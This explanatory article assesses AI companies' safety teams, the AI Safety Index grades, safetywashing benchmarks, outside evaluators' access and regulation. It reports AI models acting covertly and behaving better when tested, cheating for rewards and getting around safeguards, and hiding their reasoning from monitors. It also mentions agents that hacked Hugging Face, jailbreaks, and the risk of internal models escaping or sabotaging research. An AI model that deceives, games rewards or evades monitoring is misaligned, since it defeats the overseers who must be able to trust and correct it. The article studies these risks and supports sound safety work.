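Meta told the institute that it has a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment within Meta Superintelligence Labs, as well as an AI security team. It has also created the post of Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out risk assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer. A named post with defined duties makes it easier to hold someone responsible. However, the Chief AI Officer also approves releases, and so could have the final say in a disagreement with the director. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the company's safety framework does not specify whether the board can stop a release.

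Meta did not add loss of control to its framework as a risk category until April 2026. In the same revision, it replaced an instruction to stop development at the most dangerous level with one to continue with protections in place. Meta therefore treats loss of control more seriously in its written policy than it did before, but its safety staff have a weaker rule to invoke.

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so its safety staff, if it has any, now ultimately answer to SpaceX's management. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a "meaningful safety team". xAI's risk framework, which dates from August 2025, assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but does not identify anyone who decides whether to release a model.

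This is stronger evidence than the blanks for some other companies, because the institute has examined xAI in several editions and xAI used to answer its survey. The company did not answer the 2026 survey or Olson's questions about safety staff. It may still employ people who filter dangerous requests or test models. The evidence suggests that xAI has no substantial group working on existential risk but does not rule out a small one.

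### Chinese developers

Z.ai was the only company to give the institute a staff count, reporting at least ten technical people in its Safety Center. The centre's stated task is immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) and filtering unsafe output. Z.ai also said that it tests for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and has formal rules on scheming by models used inside the company. In its survey answers, Z.ai did not identify who does this work.

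Z.ai said it has a plan for keeping AGI under control but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and solutions are uncertain. Outsiders cannot judge a plan they haven't seen, but they should record it as unpublished rather than missing.

Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey, but the institute found that the company has one team working on the safety of its Qwen models and another on company-wide security. Reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai slightly higher marks for their safety frameworks because both have dedicated teams, even though neither has published a framework.

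DeepSeek has also published no framework, and the institute found no public strategy for existential risk and no relevant papers. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have signed a Chinese industry commitment to appoint a leader for AI safety and security and set up specialised teams. The signature makes it more likely that DeepSeek has such a team, but does not show that the team exists or works on loss of control.

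American and British companies publish voluntary frameworks partly because their governments have left much of AI safety to them. Chinese developers face more binding rules and may see less need for public promises. Under official Chinese guidance, developers should also prevent a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western disclosure habits. The reviewers were still unimpressed by developers that leave existential safety to the government. Their view seems fair, since being told to keep AI under control does not give developers a way to do it.

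### Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

The index does not cover Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The institute chose companies mainly by how their released models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and by their continued investment in frontier models. A company's absence is therefore not evidence about its safety work.

The five questions need some adjustment for these two companies. At a company as large as Microsoft, several departments may have "safety" or "responsible AI" in their names, so it is important to find out which one deals with the company's own most capable models. A company founded to build safe superintelligence may have no separate safety department, because it regards the whole company as one. In that case it is more useful to ask what the company has published and whether anyone outside its management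 could stop it.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The institute publishes the index twice a year, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth. Institute staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence comes from public documents, news reports and the survey. Collection for this edition ended on 3 June 2026.

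Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know best. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' marks for each area, then averages the six area scores to get an overall score.

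Existential safety is graded on four indicators: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its published research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in this area, a D+. No company scored above a D in the previous edition, from December 2025, according to The Independent. The rise may not mean that the companies improved, because the change is only a third of a grade and a new reviewer joined the panel.

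The overall grade is a poor guide to existential safety, which accounts for only a sixth of it. On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. A company with an A+ in the other five areas and an F in existential safety would average about 3.6, which is a B+. The separate grade for existential safety is more informative for readers interested in existential risk.

The letter grades also make small differences look larger. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 earned a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although one passage in the institute's report calls it a C+. At the bottom of the scale, the grades hide differences because an F covers every score below 0.7. Meta and xAI both have an F for existential safety, although Meta has named teams, a director and nine papers.

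#### Checking Google DeepMind's D

Google DeepMind's lower grade is surprising, because its row in the first table is similar to Anthropic's and lists more papers than OpenAI's. The evidence on the four indicators may explain the grade.

| Indicator | OpenAI (D+) | Google DeepMind (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | No explicit strategy found | No explicit strategy found |
| Internal monitoring and control | A system already monitors coding agents inside the company | Promises extra safeguards if a risk assessment calls for them |
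| Published research | 28 papers | 40 papers |
| Support for outside researchers | $7.5 million for a British-run fund, free use of its models, mentors | $5 million to $15 million a year in grants, mentors |

Google DeepMind does at least as well as OpenAI on research and outside support. The clearest difference is in monitoring, where OpenAI had described a working system and Google DeepMind had mostly described plans. A reviewer who cared most about present safeguards would therefore prefer OpenAI, while one who cared most about research might prefer Google DeepMind. Reviewers' individual marks are confidential, so outsiders can't confirm that these differences explain the grades.

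The gap could also be tiny. A D covers averages from 1.0 up to 1.3, where a D+ begins. If five reviewers graded this area and one had given Google DeepMind a C instead of a D, its average would have been 0.2 higher, which could have been enough for a D+.

The institute distinguishes between a strategy that a company's leaders have adopted and a proposal from its researchers. The safety team's 2025 paper is a long research plan, but it is only a proposal, so the institute found no strategy at the company. The D is therefore a reasonable mark for the company's readiness, though it describes the team's work poorly. OpenAI's D+ should also be read with caution, because the institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and showed how much the company's monitoring could miss.

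#### What critics say

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. Such a panel will probably give lower marks than a panel of sceptics. This affects the overall level of the grades more than the ranking, because similarly worried reviewers grade every company.

The reviewers' opinions about methods may affect the ranking too. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Finding a harmful aim in a model does not remove it, but it can give a company a reason to stop training the model or not release it. The objection is therefore strongest against a company that would continue despite finding a problem.

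Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said its customers can add the controls they need, and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe. Mistral has a point about scrutiny, and the institute acknowledges that open weights give outside researchers deep access. But customers can also remove controls. Releasing open models also doesn't prevent a company from answering the institute's survey, since Z.ai did both. Max Tegmark complained in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the institute had contacted Mistral many times without getting a survey response.

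A more basic weakness is that the index scores depend on what companies disclose. The institute admits that it cannot verify most of their statements and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as whether staff feel free to object. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. A company with a good safety department would score badly if it disclosed little, and one that ignored its own impressive published documents might score fairly well until someone discovered this.

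### Whether a company's origins make a difference

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they thought it had become too commercial, and they focused their new company on existential risk. That focus shows in how openly its staff discuss extinction and in its governance, which reviewers graded B, compared with C- for Google DeepMind and D+ for Meta. But Anthropic does not have a convincing plan for existential safety, and its D+ in that category is only one step above Google DeepMind's D.

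A founder who worries about AI will not necessarily build a strong safety department. Founders can use their mission to justify building dangerous systems if they believe that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. A company's commitment to its mission can also weaken. In April 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to society as well as to its shareholders, but it gave up that status about a year later. Its founder, Elon Musk, had also helped to found OpenAI, partly because he and Sam Altman thought it dangerous for Google to control advanced AI through DeepMind.

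Meta added its teams for extreme risks long after it had become a large company with other aims. Such a department can do good work, but its staff have no founding promise to appeal to, and the company could shrink it under a new chief executive or after a bad year without contradicting its founding purpose. Google DeepMind's safety research is comparable to Anthropic's, but its parent company was founded to run a search engine, and its safety staff have no independent board or trust to turn to if Google's executives disagree with them.

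The lack of a visible safety team matters most at companies that release open weights, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. If Anthropic discovers a dangerous ability after launch, it can restrict or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so any safety staff it has must find the danger before release.

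## How to weigh whether company safety teams reduce the risk

A company can have a large, well-run safety department and still add to the danger if the department mainly helps it build stronger models sooner. Judging a safety team means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people who agree about what these teams do can still disagree about whether they reduce the risk.

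### Why safety researchers join frontier companies

Researchers inside a frontier company can study models before release and change how the company trains them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information important to its task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. Outsiders could have designed such tests but could not have retrained the models. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave better. Rare but serious failures also remained.

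Safety staff may also influence decisions without a formal veto. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies fear losing talented employees who conclude that their employer is behaving badly. Safety researchers can talk every day with the people who make models more capable, and can become witnesses if something goes wrong.

Other companies can adopt a good safety method. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results from running its own safety tests on the other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models were aligned at least as well as its own overall, but it saw worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were relatively weak at resisting jailbreaks.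 Both companies said their newer models had improved, though the models might have improved without the exchange.

### Why critics think the teams do harm

Safety work can help a company sell its products. Customers prefer an assistant that follows instructions and doesn't lie to them, and their money pays for the next, more powerful model. If unreliability would otherwise have delayed that model, the research that fixed it has made the danger arrive sooner.

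Some critics also object that safety teams make a dangerous race look respectable. A company can point to its safety researchers when it argues against stricter laws or recruits idealistic engineers, who may then spend most of their time making models more capable. Critics have made the same complaint about career advisers who recommend jobs at frontier companies to people who want to reduce the risk.

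A third objection is that many of the employees who judge the danger own shares in the company, and the value of those shares depends on its growth. This gives them a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous test result, even if they are honest. Outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest if they depend on the company for access or income, but they do not usually lose money when a launch is late.

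All three objections assume that the company would do less harm without the team. OpenAI's record gives some evidence on this. The company lost many of its long-term safety researchers in 2024 and kept releasing stronger models, so it did not need them to grow, and they evidently had not slowed it much either. Only a much larger walkout, or one by the engineers who train the models, would test whether refusing to work at a company can stop it.

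### Testing for "safetywashing"

The most specific criticism is that much of the research labeled as safety research is capability research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this claim by checking whether models that are more capable overall also get better safety scores.

1. They took 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and collected the scores of 26 chat models.
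2. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted combination that best separated the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in their results.
3. They ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, 0% that the rankings are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

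Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% a low correlation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
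| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety, even if its safety team had done nothing. Some benchmarks correlated negatively with capability, because more capable models flattered users more and answered more questions about dangerous biology correctly. Those problems would probably get worse as models became more capable, unless somebody worked on them.

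The choice of formula can determine whether a score measures safety or ability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose Model A answers half of its questions correctly, always with 50% confidence, while Model B answers 90% correctly, always with 80% confidence. Model A is perfectly calibrated, and Model B is slightly underconfident. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, is 0.25 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B. Lower is better, so Model B scores better despite its worse calibration, because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

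Ren and colleagues compared benchmarks, not research projects, so their results do not show that half of safety research is capability research. They also left out transparency, so they did not test interpretability, the largest safety subfield in the 2026 conference count. Their criticism does apply to scalable oversight, which made up 43% of the narrow count there. They found that two datasets commonly used in such research, QuALITY and the science test GPQA, mainly measure general ability. But researchers choose difficult questions to test whether a weak supervisor can catch a strong model's mistakes. The result that matters is how much the supervisor improves, which a ranking of models on the same questions can't show. Ren and colleagues went well beyond their data when they concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research.

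#### What researchers have found since

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found the same overlap with capability in tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, although more capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. One common bias score, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

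Refusing harmful requests was a clear exception, since it did not simply follow general ability. But the models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones. A company can raise its refusal score by making a model refuse more requests of both kinds, so a reader needs both refusal rates to interpret the score.

Safety scores for AI agents have further problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks, including R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The paper also compared 18 models on three of the benchmarks and found three different rankings. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful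 task an agent completes, and last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. A model may look safe on AgentHarm only because it is incompetent, since an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets much the same credit as one that refuses.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict. This is evidence that targeted safety work achieves something greater capability does not, so the original charge applies to many scores but not to the whole field.

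#### Whether useful safety work should count

Defenders of company teams can reply that a good safety method ought to improve the product. Better brakes let people drive faster, but they are still safety equipment. If a company found a reliable way to stop models lying, customers would pay for it, and other companies would have a reason to copy it without waiting for a law. Companies will be tempted to drop a method that makes a model worse.

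A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability may be a sign of success. If every leading company adopted a method that prevents jailbreaks, the most capable models would also be the hardest to jailbreak, and scores on a jailbreak benchmark would start to correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility and say researchers could then move on to problems that scale does not solve.

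Their correlations are more useful for deciding what to work on next than for dismissing past work. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, or customers will insist on a solution, an extra safety researcher adds little. It also matters whether the total danger falls, because a company that makes its models better behaved may still make the world more dangerous if it also makes them much more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be less safe than the primitive GPT-2, because GPT-5 can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

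### Culture and headcount

Some observers think a company's attitude to danger matters more than the size of its safety team. A post on the blog thezvi argues that people determined to get around a rule can always find a way, so safety rules work only where staff care about the rules' purpose. The post rates Anthropic's culture above OpenAI's but complains that many people at Anthropic expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. This judgement comes largely from the blogger's own conversations, which others can't check.

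Former OpenAI employees provide firmer evidence. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, wrote that he never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, another former employee, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Achiam thinks practices that worked for the models of 2025 are no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

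Culture matters most in situations that the rules do not cover. A more worried staff at OpenAI might have stopped the suspicious activity that preceded the Hugging Face breach. But worried people still need enough time and colleagues to read the evidence. Culture is easy for a company to claim and hard for outsiders to measure, so headcount remains useful even though it measures something less important.

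Even an excellent culture is not enough if nobody knows how to align the model. Robinson has said that alignment is a scientific problem that more money or effort would not solve.

### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries. One is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to win rewards by cheating and to get around its safeguards. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

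The sources disagreed about what to do. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted training to stop. Several also feared that executives would put profit before safety and thought the executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

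OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic is right about internal models, since a model used only by employees could still escape or sabotage research. In the statements quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, neither company answers the charge that executives would choose profit.

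Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them, because they chose to talk and the most worried employees may be the most willing to do so. They are still valuable witnesses, because they know about models that outsiders have not seen and took a risk by describing them. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outside organisation, would be much better evidence.

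The report supports parts of both cases. Employees who understood the danger could recognise it and warn people, as defenders of inside work would hope. But they had not solved the problem, and some went to a reporter because they did not trust their executives to act on it.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited outside evaluators into their offices, on quite different terms. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR laptops, desks and internal tools broadly comparable to those its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of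 model architecture.

METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators at the middle level get less information but can also publish without permission, while those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. The statement that Anthropic works with outside evaluators could therefore refer to very different degrees of independence.

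OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

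| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what a risk assessor there can see | Its own findings, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
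| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

None of these agreements is known to let an assessor stop a training run or a release. An assessor can only persuade the company, or publish something embarrassing enough that others pressure the company.

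#### The limits of access by consent

A company can hide an awkward fact by calling it confidential. METR has some protection against this at Anthropic, because it may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo may similarly explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report in a separate review that summer, but could publish only a broad summary and could not reveal what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had repaired the faults they found in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

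Limiting what assessors examine can hide problems as effectively as redacting their report. None of the four assessments at OpenAI is designed to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, thezvi notes. The assessors also cannot read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on Apollo's approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager would probably not raise it under those terms. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

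Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises terms that often let OpenAI approve both the individual assessors and the staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these terms come from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An assessor that might sell itself to a company has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it, which can weaken the assessor's independence.

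Even with full access, a small team can read only a fraction of what a frontier company produces. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a security specialist said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to use AI agents for much of their analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

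Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank cannot refuse, METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Government testing often depends on a company's consent too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under a voluntary agreement, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer it was using. That testing was useful, but a company with more to hide could decline it.

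### Whistleblowers and regulators

Employees can reveal things that assessors were never allowed to see, but they may lose influence or stock options by doing so. In 2024 a report commissioned by the US State Department collected private concerns from staff at frontier companies. Many expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly, one of the report's authors told TIME (*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). OpenAI's contracts had also required departing staff to keep silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. Sam Altman said OpenAI removed those clauses in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

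California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, and reckless work on AI may be legal. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or evaluators such as METR among those to whom an employee may safely report.

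A regulator can investigate a company's models without its permission. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

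These powers are much stronger than an assessor's, but they mainly concern models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Courts may have to settle how far this exemption covers a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The Commission also cannot recall an AI system that has already escaped.

The United States might create a direct power to stop training, though it might be hard to use. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Under it, the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a court in Washington that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Anthropic has reason to fear that officials might misuse a broader power, since parts of the Trump administration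 have been hostile to the company. Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that no single official could block action. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the parts of the bill that limit the states' powers, but the changes apparently won't let states halt training.

### Judging a particular team

Five kinds of evidence would help a reader decide whether a team reduces existential risk.

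1. The team does work that the company would not do merely to sell its products.
2. Its results improve by more than greater capability alone would explain.
3. Its findings have changed a decision at real cost to the company.
4. Other developers have adopted its methods.
5. Independent people can examine its work and publish their disagreements.

Failing any of these criteria counts against a team, though missing evidence should count less than evidence of failure. The third criterion is the hardest to meet and the most informative.

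The Anthropic staff who assess catastrophic risks are a good test case because METR has reviewed their work. In February 2026, the company published a broad Risk Report and a narrower report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it.

| Evidence | Anthropic's risk assessors |
|---|---|
| Work beyond product needs | For: few customers would ask for a report on sabotage |
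| Improvement beyond capability | Does not apply directly, since they judge models and do not train them |
| A costly decision | No public case found |
| Adoption elsewhere | Weakly for: OpenAI now proposes similar safety documents, but Anthropic's example may not be the reason |
| Outside examination | For: METR saw unredacted material and published its criticisms |

METR received the unredacted sabotage report and other materials, and it reviewed both Anthropic's argument and Anthropic's redactions (METR, 2026). That is good evidence of openness. However, METR published the review in March, more than a month after Anthropic released the model, so the published review could not have affected the release.

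The quality of the evidence was more troubling. For the Risk Report, Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Its models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, which could therefore no longer settle the question. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The staff surveyed know the work better than almost anyone, but they are few and have an interest in the answer.

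On this evidence, Anthropic's risk assessors have made the company's reasoning easier to criticise, which is a benefit that a purely commercial company might not have provided. There is no public evidence yet that the assessors have prevented a dangerous release.
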